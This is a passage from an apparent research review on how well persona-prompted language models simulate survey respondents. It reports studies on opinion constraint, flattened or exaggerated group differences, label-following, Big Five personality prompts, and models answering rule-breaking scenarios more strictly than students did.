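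The simulated respondents had substantially higher constraint than real people. Barrie and Cerina then accounted for the traits in the persona, in effect measuring how closely opinions are linked among people with the same traits. If a model made every Democrat support gun permits and legal abortion and every Republican oppose both, the two opinions would have a correlation of 1 across the whole population, but there would be no variation within either party to correlate. Real people who share a party sometimes disagree, and their opinions may still be linked for other reasons. Accounting for traits reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, so most of the links between a simulated person's opinions came from the traits in the prompt.

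The models overemphasised the main left-right scale and missed weaker patterns that cut across it. For example, someone who wants more redistribution but opposes abortion doesn't fit neatly on that scale. A simulation that leaves out such people will overstate how often people who disagree on one issue also disagree on another, which matters for anyone using it to simulate a debate.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measures the problem in newer models. Its personas specified age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows results for one of its three surveys, in which 622 Americans recruited online answered 14 questions about climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the human value, so a perfect simulation would score about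 1.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the least realistic on every measure. The procedure may explain some of this. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions together, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the internal probabilities that the researchers used for the other two, and seeing the questions together could make any model more consistent. Even so, the result is no evidence that better models alone will solve the problem.

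After researchers adjusted the answers to each question to match the real distribution, correlations between unrelated issues were still about 1.5 times too high for Qwen and 2.4 times too high for Gemma. Making the models answer more randomly reduced the correlations but also made the answers less consistent. The real participants switched sides on 8% of the questions when they answered again ten days later. Qwen personas with more randomness, an instruction to be diverse or an added life story switched on 15% to 18% when asked twice. In a simulated debate, many of these switches would look like successful persuasion.

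### Coherent answers and a narrow range

The same fault appears in questionnaires unrelated to politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change. The models answered as 100 of these employees, based on facts such as age, education, job role and sector.

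Questionnaires of this kind divide their questions into subscales that measure related but distinct things. The engagement questionnaire, for instance, has subscales for vigour, dedication and absorption. In the human answers, 33% of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to pass a standard test of distinctness, compared with an average of 67% in the simulated answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may classify a profile as "hardworking" and then answer every question about work to match, but they did not test this.

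*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating it as a failure when synthetic responses have a cleaner structure than human ones. A researcher could easily mistake this coherence for quality, since psychologists usually want questionnaire items to agree with one another.

The simulated employees also used a narrower range of answers. The standard deviation of each person's answers across the questionnaire averaged 1.19 points for real people and 0.79 for simulated ones. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the middle more often, much like the simulated stances in the British experiment.

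Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several aspects of realism, including answer distributions and correlations, into a score from 0 to 1. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89 when compared with the full sample. The best of the 37 models scored 0.81, about the same as a Gaussian copula, which scored 0.82. A copula draws random answers that follow the distributions and correlations in real data, and this one was fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees. The models had no real answers to the questionnaire, so matching the copula is a respectable result for the best model.

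The models did worse on a further test, in which the researchers trained a classifier to tell real respondents from simulated ones. Given one real respondent and one simulated by the typical model, the classifier would pick out the simulated one 99% of the time. It could not distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones.

The errors also carried over into later analysis. A regression fitted to real employees' attitudes and engagement explained 28% of the variation in other employees' performance ratings. Regressions fitted to simulated employees predicted real people's ratings worse, on average, than giving everyone the mean rating. Four of the 37 language models produced regressions as good as the human one, but the model with the highest overall score was not among them.

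One result goes against the general pattern of over-determination. When the researchers switched only the job role in a profile between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. Changing the gender moved the answers by 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly. Models evidently don't exaggerate every group difference, and they may exaggerate differences between job roles less than differences between political groups.

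### Persona prompts against no persona

Removing the persona and seeing whether the results get worse is a simpler check than lookup tables or copulas, which need real answers. In the Lithuanian study, the full profile scored 0.18 higher on average than a prompt that only asked for a typical Lithuanian employee. More detail did not always help. Profiles with gender and age scored 0.67, adding role and education lowered this to 0.61, and the full profile reached 0.70. The full profile included the person's own ratings of how much their organisation was changing and how much the changes affected them, which bear directly on a questionnaire about change.

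The improvement doesn't show that the models simulated individual employees accurately. Without a profile, all 100 simulated employees have the same prompt, so they differ only through randomness in the model's answers. Different profiles make them differ more systematically, which can improve the correlations even if the model gets most individuals wrong.

Taday Morocho and colleagues ran the check on individuals, using 31 World Values Survey questions and about 2,350 American respondents per model. Each model answered once with the eight-fact persona and once without it.

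| | Exact answers without persona | Exact answers with persona | Partial-credit score without persona | Partial-credit score with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 0.627 | 0.627 |

Adding the persona did not significantly change either model's overall performance. Both did better than random guessing with or without it. A model given no information about the person can still predict which answers are popular.

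A more demanding baseline would be always predicting the most common real answer to each question. A model without a persona gives much the same answer to everyone, and no fixed answer can be right more often than the most common one. Llama's persona prompts did not beat its answers without a persona, so they would be unlikely to beat this baseline. Taday Morocho and colleagues did not include it, so it is unclear whether Qwen's slightly higher score reflects any information about individuals.

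Both models are small, and Llama-2-13B dates from 2023. Each model answered each question only once per person, so the results don't show how much the answers vary between runs. Larger models may well use a persona better, but establishing that would require a similar test.

Accuracy hardly changed overall or on most questions, but it changed a lot on a few. For example, the persona helped both models predict the exact answer on confidence in the United Nations. It also shifted errors from one group to another. Llama's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for the 506 people with low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for the 1,595 with middle incomes. The largest shifts were in the smallest groups, where a few people can change the result, so researchers who use personas to study a minority have the least evidence that the personas work.

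## Giving a model someone else's profile

Taday Morocho and colleagues removed the persona and saw little change in overall accuracy. A different test replaces the respondent's persona with a stranger's. If the stranger's age, income and religion improve the answers as much as the respondent's own, the model can't be using those facts to learn about the respondent. Wang, Shan and Ku ran this test in *Necessary for What?* and found that a stranger's profile worked about as well as the right one for estimating a whole population's opinions, but made comparisons between groups worse. They also found label-following, meaning that the differences between groups in the model's answers come more from the label in the prompt than from the individual described.

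### The profiles and the models

The researchers used two surveys of Americans. In the first, 1,000 members of the Pew Research Center's survey panel answered 63 questions in 2019 about economic inequality. In the second, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), 1,513 people answered 27 questions in 2023 about national identity, immigration and trust.

For each question, the model saw eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. A fixed rule picked these eight without regard to what the person had said, and on the Pew panel it skipped questions closely related to the one being predicted. The eight answers stayed the same while the researchers varied the profile next to them:

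- the respondent's own 15 facts, such as age, education, income, race and religion
- the 15 facts of another respondent, picked at random
- ten facts from the census record of a random American adult
- a synthetic persona with four or nine facts, from a set that a generator had produced to match the American population
- no profile, only the country.

They tried the census records and synthetic personas only on the Pew panel. None of the profiles included party or ideology, although some of the earlier answers were political.

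Anyone can download eleven of the models, which have 7 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 4, OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The researchers read the probability of every permitted answer directly from these models. They also ran the Pew questions on three models available only through their developers' servers: GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

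For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same earlier answers and profile facts, and tested it only on people left out of the fitting. This shows how well a method trained on real answers to the question can predict people's answers from the same inputs.

### What the right profile adds

To score predictions about individuals, the researchers used the Brier score, which compares the model's probabilities with the answer the person gave:

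Brier score = sum over all options of (predicted probability − 1 if the person chose that option, or − 0 if not)²

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three options and the person chose the first, the score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A perfect prediction scores 0. Adding the respondent's own profile lowered the median model's score by only 3% on the Pew panel and 1% on the ISSP. The regression improved slightly less, so the profile contained little additional useful information once the models had eight of the person's answers.

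The models estimated population distributions poorly with or without a profile. With the earlier answers alone, between 22% and 51% of a model's simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 2% for the regression. Adding the right profile improved the median model by less than one percentage point, and a random respondent's profile helped about as much. When the researchers removed the eight earlier answers, adding a profile helped far more, but it still didn't matter whose profile it was. Right and wrong profiles both improved the Pew estimates by 10.2 points.

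The wrong profile can work here because shuffling the profiles changes who has which one, but not how many rich people, Catholics and pensioners are in the full set. If each label shifts the model's answer by about the same amount whoever it is attached to, the average comes out the same. The synthetic personas were detailed, with nine facts including occupation and city, but they made the population estimates worse than using no profile.

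Group comparisons did depend on having the right profile. For each question, the researchers compared how often two groups chose one side of the scale, such as the shares of high and low earners who own no stocks. They kept differences of at least five percentage points that chance was unlikely to explain, which left 1,281 on the Pew panel and 1,268 on the ISSP. A model reproduced a difference if its answers passed the same test in the same direction. The table shows the results for the Pew panel.

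| Profile beside the eight answers | Reproduced by median model | Reproduced by regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 41.8% |
| Respondent's own, 15 facts | 41.8% | 82.2% |
| Respondent's own, 10 facts | 40.0% | 72.8% |
| Respondent's own, 4 facts | 31.3% | 65.8% |
| Random respondent's, 10 facts | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Census record, 10 facts | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 facts | 18.0% | 40.4% |

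Wrong profiles hardly affected the regression's performance because it was trained on mismatched data and could learn that the profiles were useless. The language models could not learn this from data, and their prompt stated that the personal information described the respondent, so relying on it should not count against them. The first two rows offer a more informative comparison because all the information there was true, and the models still recovered about half as many differences as the regression.

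The researchers themselves were concerned about privacy. In the public data file, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of their Pew respondents, the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two together 90%. A company that only wants population averages loses little by leaving the profile out of the prompt, since a researcher can still use the records to sort the finished answers into groups.

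### Sorting the answers by label and by person

The random profiles let researchers separate the effect of the label from differences between the people themselves. Suppose Maria earns $120,000 and Tom earns $40,000. After the shuffle, one prompt contains Maria's eight real answers and an income of $40,000, and another contains Tom's answers and an income of $120,000. A researcher can then group the model's predictions by the income in the prompt or by the person's real income. If the gap between rich and poor appears only in the first grouping, it comes from the label.

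In the Pew survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With shuffled profiles, the median model produced a 51-point gap between people whose prompts gave those two income ranges. When the same predictions were grouped by people's actual incomes, the gap was 2 points. Eight genuine answers from each respondent had almost no effect on the gap.

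Across all the differences, predictions from shuffled profiles reproduced 36% on the Pew panel when the researchers sorted them by label and 12% when sorted by person. On the ISSP, the figures were 25% and 12%. As a check, the researchers took the predictions made without any profile and sorted them by the randomly assigned labels. This reproduced about 1%, so random sorting doesn't create such differences by itself.

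Some label-following is sensible, because income predicts who owns stocks and a predictor with no reason to doubt a stated income should use it. The regression also followed the labels when it was trained on correct profiles and then given shuffled ones. But it still reproduced 27% of the Pew differences by people's actual attributes, more than twice the median model's share. The language models' fault is that they made too little use of the person's own answers. Giving them more answers may not fix this, since in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with long personal histories did only marginally better than generic personas.

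This weakens the popular practice of validating simulated respondents by checking whether they show the same group differences as real people. When given strangers' profiles sorted by label, models still reproduced 80% of the Pew differences they had reproduced with the right profiles. A model can therefore pass much of the check without using any information about the individual. An agent in a simulated debate then starts with an opinion that suits its income bracket or church, whatever else the prompt contains about the person.

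Removing facts from the profile also shows where the group differences come from. When Wang, Shan and Ku shortened the profile, the share of group differences that the median model reproduced fell by 7.6 to 14 percentage points for the removed attributes, but by no more than 2.5 points for those that remained. Without religion in the prompt, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups instead of 23%. The regression could still reproduce half of these differences from the remaining facts and answers.

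Suchecki and Florès removed facts from their European personas, which included no earlier answers that the models could use instead. Removing the three most influential facts eliminated about half of the variation the persona had produced. When they removed only the most influential fact, the second became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. The models seem to rely on whichever available label is closest in meaning to the question, although the researchers stress that they observed this in the answers and not inside the model.

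### Circumstances and attitudes

Most of the group differences the models produced were too small, which is called flattening. The median model's typical difference was about a fifth of the real one. In the Pew survey, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say they did not want the government to prioritise reducing economic inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points even when the prompt included race, while the regression gave a gap of 17 points.

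The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as their debts and savings, than on their attitudes, such as what the government should provide. With the right profile, the median model reproduced 76% of the 474 differences in circumstances in the Pew data, but only 22% of the 807 differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. The table gives results by type of group, with all eleven models pooled.

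| Groups defined by | Circumstances reproduced | Attitudes reproduced | Attitudes reversed | Attitudes reproduced by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83% | 42% | 9% | 83% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 2% | 86% |
| Education | 84% | 28% | 9% | 75% |
| Marital status | 71% | 27% | 5% | 80% |
| Age | 59% | 23% | 13% | 82% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 6% | 80% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 9% | 77% |

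Initial beliefs are attitudes, so the 22% is the more relevant figure for giving an agent a starting opinion. Models may reproduce differences in circumstances better because circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, so a model can work them out from the label. Attitudes vary more within every group. The median model missed large differences in attitude as well as small ones. Among differences of at least 20 points, it reproduced 92% of those in circumstances but only 34% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 94% of the large attitude differences, so the inputs contained enough information to find them.

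The split is exploratory. The researchers sorted the questions by their wording after noticing the pattern in comparisons by race, so the race row is not an independent test of it. They had also looked at religious affiliation before sorting the questions.

Some models reversed the differences between groups. Roman Catholics in the Pew survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. In the ISSP, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, and six models reversed this. The regression reversed neither difference, which suggests that the models learned these associations from their training text.

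Overall, about one in nine of the differences the models produced pointed in the wrong direction. The share was about a quarter for religious affiliation on the Pew panel and almost half for ethnic origin on the ISSP. A reversed difference does more damage than a missed one, because a researcher who sees a clear gap may act on it instead of looking elsewhere.

### Larger and hosted models

Wang, Shan and Ku tested a smaller and a larger model in five of the families. In each family, the larger model reproduced more differences on the Pew panel, by 6 to 18 points. "Typical size" in the table is the median ratio of the simulated difference to the real one, so 1 would be correct and 0 would mean no simulated difference.

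| Predictor | Pew differences reproduced | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 29.7% | 0.02 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40.8% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.2% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.2% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.5% | 0.64 |
| Regression | 82.2% | 0.74 |

The best models flattened differences only mildly. Gemma 4 31B's median difference was closer to full size than the regression's, but it reproduced far fewer differences than the regression did, so many must have been too small or absent. Claude Haiku 5.5 reproduced 36.2% of the differences, but its probabilities were written out in its answers rather than read from inside the model, so the researchers compare it with the other models only on whether a profile helped or hurt.

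With the right profile, the two GPT models' predictions about individuals improved about twice as much as the median downloadable model's. GPT-6.1 Terra's population estimates improved only a third as much with a stranger's profile as with the right one. Even so, GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced no more group differences than the best downloadable models.

Average error is a poor way to choose between models, because it can fall while the number of reversals rises. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the right profile reduced its average error on the Pew differences by 1.9 points but increased the number it reversed by 104. Larger models produced fewer new reversals, but four of the five larger downloadable models still reversed more differences with the profile than without it.

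### Why some simulations flatten and others exaggerate

Flattening seems to contradict the over-determination that Chen and colleagues found with demographic prompts, but other studies have found each effect. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models compressed the differences between groups more and less concerned about climate change, and Verasight's models did the same to differences among voters. Bang and colleagues found that models exaggerated the gaps between parties.

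*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared persona-prompted answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models made group differences too small or too large depending on the topic, so a model can't be classed as simply "flattening" or "exaggerating" them. The models also rarely identified the groups that differed most, and sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

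The group answers were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This baseline ignores group differences but gets the overall level right. Suppose 60% of city residents and 50% of rural residents support a tax, and the groups are the same size. Giving both groups the average of 55% is wrong by five points for each. A model that gives 75% and 65% has the difference exactly right but is wrong by 15 points for each. So a model can be less accurate than the average even if its group differences are right, and the 22% to 51% errors in Wang, Shan and Ku's population estimates show how far off the level can be. But an error in the overall level can't explain why Ratto's models were wrong about which groups differed most.

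*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the same baseline by how many real interviews would give equal accuracy. On 113 recent poll questions, using the overall result as the estimate for each party's supporters was as accurate as interviewing about 11 of that party's supporters. With the overall result in the prompt, three small models were only as accurate as 3 to 9 interviews, while Qwen3.8-27B matched 20. Supplying the overall result can thus correct the general level of a model's estimates, but a weak model may still make them less accurate by adjusting for the group.

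Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) also reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Researchers often use simulation because some groups are hard to recruit, and those groups often include the disadvantaged people in Ratto's study.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why they disagree about the size of group differences.

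| Study | Earlier answers in prompt | Form of answer | Simulated group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shan and Ku | Eight, or none | Mostly internal probabilities | Mostly too small |
| Morris and colleagues | None | Probabilities | Too small between parties |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Single answers and written probabilities | Too large |
| Bang and colleagues | None | Internal probabilities for two of three models | Too large between parties |
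| Smith | Yes | Single answers | Too large |

Whether a model flattens or exaggerates the difference between groups can depend on the form of its answers. Suppose it gives every member of one group a 55% chance of agreeing and every member of another group 45%, when the real gap is 30 points. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 10 points, which flattens the difference. Keeping only each person's most likely answer gives 100% against 0%, which exaggerates it. Drawing answers at random in proportion to the probabilities would keep the gap near 10 points, but when models write single answers, those answers often vary too little for that. When Suchecki and Florès repeated the same prompts, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile.

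Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that single answers could enlarge the small differences they found, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues tried both forms of answer and found that group membership had too much influence in each. Bang and colleagues found exaggerated party gaps even when they used internal probabilities. The form of the answer probably matters, but it can't explain the whole disagreement.

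Researchers have also measured different things. Chen and colleagues' main measure, η², is the share of variation that lies between groups, and it can rise while the gap between group averages shrinks. If two equally sized groups of real people have averages 0.5 points apart and a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group, η² is 0.25² / (0.25² + 1.2²), or about 4%. If the simulated groups have averages only 0.3 points apart but a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, η² is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.3²), or 20%. One researcher could correctly report that the simulation narrowed the gap, and another that group membership accounted for about five times as much of the variation in the simulation as in the real data.

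*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulated Korean citizens from the same demographic group were far more alike than real ones, and that the differences between groups were often wrong. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people matched in the same way. On a divisive question about the environment, the personas put demographic groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons, about what guessing would achieve. The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, though, because Chen and colleagues and Bang and colleagues measured the gaps between groups directly and also found them too wide.

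The earlier answers look like a less promising explanation. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed them, the share of Pew differences that models reproduced with the right profile fell only from 41.8% to 40.4% in the seven models they tested. They did not report whether the differences changed in size. But Smith found that the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents, which also had earlier answers, exaggerated group differences.

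Model size has a clearer effect within the downloadable families, where larger models flattened group differences less. The evidence is mixed on whether even more capable models exaggerate these differences. GPT-6.1-Sol had the widest party gap in Bang and colleagues' comparison, which is consistent with exaggeration, but GPT-6-sol made group differences too small in Verasight's election forecasts. Nobody has tested a range of models on the same questions to see whether more capable models switch from understating differences to exaggerating them.

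The subject of the question matters, but nobody has established why. Some of the most extreme exaggerations involve party or ideology, which Wang, Shan and Ku left out of their profiles, so a political label may affect a model more than a religious or ethnic one. But there is also evidence against this explanation. Morris and colleagues' model moved both parties towards the middle. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a study with preregistered predictions, simulated respondents reproduced the direction of group differences on three of four attributes, all but ideology. In the pilot, they got the direction right for ideology on only 12 of 32 questions.

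The distinction between circumstances and attitudes doesn't settle the question either. The models Ratto tested erased group differences in reports of access to services and other lived experience, which are circumstances, while enlarging some differences by education, sex and race. Perhaps models reproduce a circumstance well only when it follows obviously from the label, as savings follow from income. To test this directly, researchers could calculate how much of the real variation in answers to each question the profile explains, and check whether the models' errors depend on that amount. They could test most of the other explanations at the same time by running the same models on those questions with and without party in the profile, and scoring both the models' probabilities and their single answers.

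## Big Five prompts and the attitudes they produce

Many persona prompts give a person's Big Five scores along with demographic facts, in the hope that the model will infer the person's opinions from their personality. This assumes that a model told it is disagreeable will both fill in a personality questionnaire as a disagreeable person would and give the opinions that disagreeable people tend to hold. There is good evidence for the questionnaire answers but much less evidence about the opinions, and a model can do very well on the questionnaire while getting the opinions wrong.

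### Setting a trait and checking it

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues developed a method for giving a model a personality and testing the result. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The method starts from adjectives that psychologists use to mark the low and high ends of each trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. The researchers expanded an existing list of 70 adjectives to 104, then added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait.

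After reading such a prompt, the model took a 300-item personality test. For 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the scores followed the prompted levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied more across models. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible shift between the lowest and highest levels was four points. The shift was 3.67 points for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B but only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

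A persona of a real person must set all five traits at once, which was harder than setting one. When the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, the median agreeableness score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. With all five traits in the prompt, it rose from 2.88 to 3.52. Prompts controlled the largest models' scores better, and GPT-4o's scores still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

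The researchers had first checked whether a personality test measures anything coherent in a language model. They combined 50 short biographies with 25 variations in the wording of the questions, and had each model answer two personality tests and 11 related questionnaires under every combination. They then ran three checks on the answers:

- Two tests of the same trait should agree. GPT-4o's did, with an average correlation of 0.90.
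- Tests of different traits should agree less. For GPT-4o, the correlations between them were lower by 0.48 on average.
- Each trait should be linked to the things it goes with in people. Agreeable people score low on aggression questionnaires, for example, and so did the larger models when their agreeableness scores were high.

Scores on the two tests were essentially uncorrelated in all three sizes of Llama 2 without post-training. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82.

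All three checks compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, which Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness, so they had four models write social media posts and used separate software to estimate personality from the text. The estimates correlated with the models' test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The researchers count this as a success, and it does show that the prompt affects more than multiple-choice answers. But the correlation is too strong for a realistic simulation of people, because a real extravert's posts often give little sign of extraversion.

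In one of their examples, posts written for a persona with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. The researchers suspect that the training text ties certain traits too closely to certain kinds of people. The real link between openness and politics is weak.

### Describing a trait in the words of its test

A prompt for high extraversion describes the model as talkative, and one of the questionnaires then includes the item "someone who is talkative" for the model to rate itself on. A simple program could pass this test by using a thesaurus to find statements that resemble the adjectives in its prompt and agreeing with them. The researchers created this overlap partly on purpose. They matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower traits that the main test measures, and a specialist wrote new adjectives where the list had gaps.

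Agreement between two tests is informative for people because nobody has told them what to answer, and they draw on what they know about years of their own behaviour. A model answers both tests from the same few words in the prompt. The related questionnaires only partly solve this problem, since a statement about losing one's temper is close in meaning to an adjective for low agreeableness. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the models succeed through the same language skills that help them follow instructions and understand text.

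No Big Five trait is defined by an opinion about a basic income. To predict that opinion accurately from a trait, a model would need information about how people with the trait actually answer, including how often they disagree with one another.

*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, used cruder prompts, with one word or short phrase for each trait. One character was "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". The characters' questionnaire scores matched their descriptions, and human readers could recognise some of the traits in their writing, though less accurately when they knew a model had written it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, object that such prompts make every trait either present or absent, although most people are somewhere in between.

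Even the questionnaire answers can fail to match the assigned trait when it is unflattering. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (2026), told six small or inexpensive models that they were high or low on one trait, then gave them a 50-item test 100 times for each setting. The models were mostly convincing when told they were high on a trait. When told they were low in agreeableness, four of the six usually did not agree that they insult people, and Gemma 2 never agreed in 100 attempts. When told they were low in openness, Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku never denied having a rich vocabulary. A simulated population built on such models would have too few rude people and too few people who think poorly of their own abilities.

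### From questionnaires to decisions

Huang and colleagues tested both claims, using real people's answers to the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They wrote each personality into the prompt in four ways. One version listed only whether the person was high or low on each trait, and another added a few adjectives. A third gave all 60 statements with the person's numerical answers, such as "Tends to be quiet: 2". The fourth turned every answer into a sentence, such as "I am rarely quiet".

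In the questionnaire experiment, five models played 438 people and rated themselves on 40 adjectives from a different personality test, which the real people had also taken. The people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.80 on average. GPT-4o reached 0.91 with the numerical prompt and 0.90 with the sentences, so its agents were more consistent across the two tests than the people were.

With the high-or-low prompts, the correlation between people's full scores and GPT-4o's ratings fell to 0.59, because most ratings piled up at the ends of the scale. The cut-off made this worse, because Huang and colleagues labelled any average above 2.5 as high. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so people slightly below the middle were also labelled high. Under the more detailed of these prompts, GPT-4o's ratings for "envious" and "fretful" had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.41 among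 people, so the agents were almost never fretful without also being envious.

In the experiment on decisions, 276 students at a Canadian university filled in the BFI-2 and read ten short scenarios. Five involved a risk, such as leaving a stable job to start a business. The other five involved a conflict between a rule and sympathy for someone, such as whether to report a best friend for cheating in an exam. The students rated what they would do from 1 to 10, and each model then answered as each of the students.

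The table compares the students with GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues judged the closest match when the prompt used sentences. Each figure is a standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which the answer changes when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other four stay the same.

| Trait | Taking risks: students | GPT-4o, sentences | GPT-4o, numbers | Following rules: students | GPT-4o, sentences | GPT-4o, numbers |
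|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.04 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.31 |
| Neuroticism | −0.19 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.31 | 0.22 |

Five of the students' associations were statistically significant: openness, extraversion and neuroticism with risk, and conscientiousness and neuroticism with rules. With the sentence prompt, GPT-4o got the direction of all five right but made each at least twice as strong as among the students, so personality labels also led to over-determination. Some other models came closer on particular traits. For example, GPT-4's coefficient for conscientiousness and rules was 0.24, almost the same as the students' 0.21. But all five models exaggerated the link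 between extraversion and risk, with coefficients from 0.65 to 0.81.

With the numerical prompt, GPT-4o's neurotic agents followed rules more than others did, whereas neurotic students followed them less. The same prompt format had produced the 0.91 on the questionnaire, so a researcher who checked the personas only with a second personality test would have approved them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model has to translate the numbers into meanings before it can apply them to a decision, and that it loses some information in doing so. They did not test this explanation, but the result is a reason to be careful with any persona that gives personality as numerical scores.

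The sentence prompt may also have succeeded partly because of its instructions. Before the scenarios, it told every agent that its personality affected its decisions and actions, which survey respondents are not told.

### When exaggeration makes a trait worse than useless

A model that gets the direction of a link right can still predict individuals worse than one that ignores the trait altogether. Suppose a trait has a correlation of r with an opinion, and a simulator moves its answer by b standard deviations of real opinion for each standard deviation of the trait. If the simulator has the average opinion right and adds no random variation, its error is:

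average squared error = (1 − r² + (b − r)²) × variance of the real opinions

1 − r² is the variation the trait can't explain, and (b − r)² is the error added by using the wrong slope. The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.2, which is typical between a trait and an attitude.

| Slope the simulator uses | Average squared error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the trait) | 1.00 |
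| 0.2 (correct) | 0.96 |
| 0.4 (twice too steep) | 1.00 |
| 0.6 (three times too steep) | 1.12 |

Using the trait correctly reduces the error by 4%. Doubling the slope cancels that gain, and tripling it makes the predictions 12% worse than they would be without the trait. The break-even point is twice the true slope, however strongly the trait predicts the attitude.

GPT-4o's coefficients can't go directly into this formula because they are in standard deviations of the model's answers, which varied less than the students' answers. Its slopes are therefore less extreme than they look in the table. Huang and colleagues did not report the individual errors that would show whether the personality descriptions helped.

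### The effect of safety training

The newer models were also much stricter than the students. With the sentence prompt, GPT-4o's average answer on the ten-point scale was higher than the students' by 3.1 points for reporting the friend who cheated, 2.9 for reporting a struggling colleague who took office supplies, and 2.3 for refusing to buy alcohol for a teenage nephew. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was 0.8 points more lenient than the students about the cheating.

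Huang and colleagues attribute the strictness to safety training, the part of post-training in which developers discourage a model from helping with harmful or illegal acts. This is plausible because all three scenarios involve breaking a rule or law, but the models also differ in many other ways. Comparing versions of one model from before and after safety training would test the explanation better.

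The links with personality remained despite this shift. Conscientious agents were still stricter than careless ones, even though most answers were between 8 and 10. A researcher using such a simulation could correctly conclude that conscientiousness goes with following rules and still badly misjudge how many people would report a friend. In a simulated debate about exam cheating, hardly any agents would start out lenient.

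### Personality and false news

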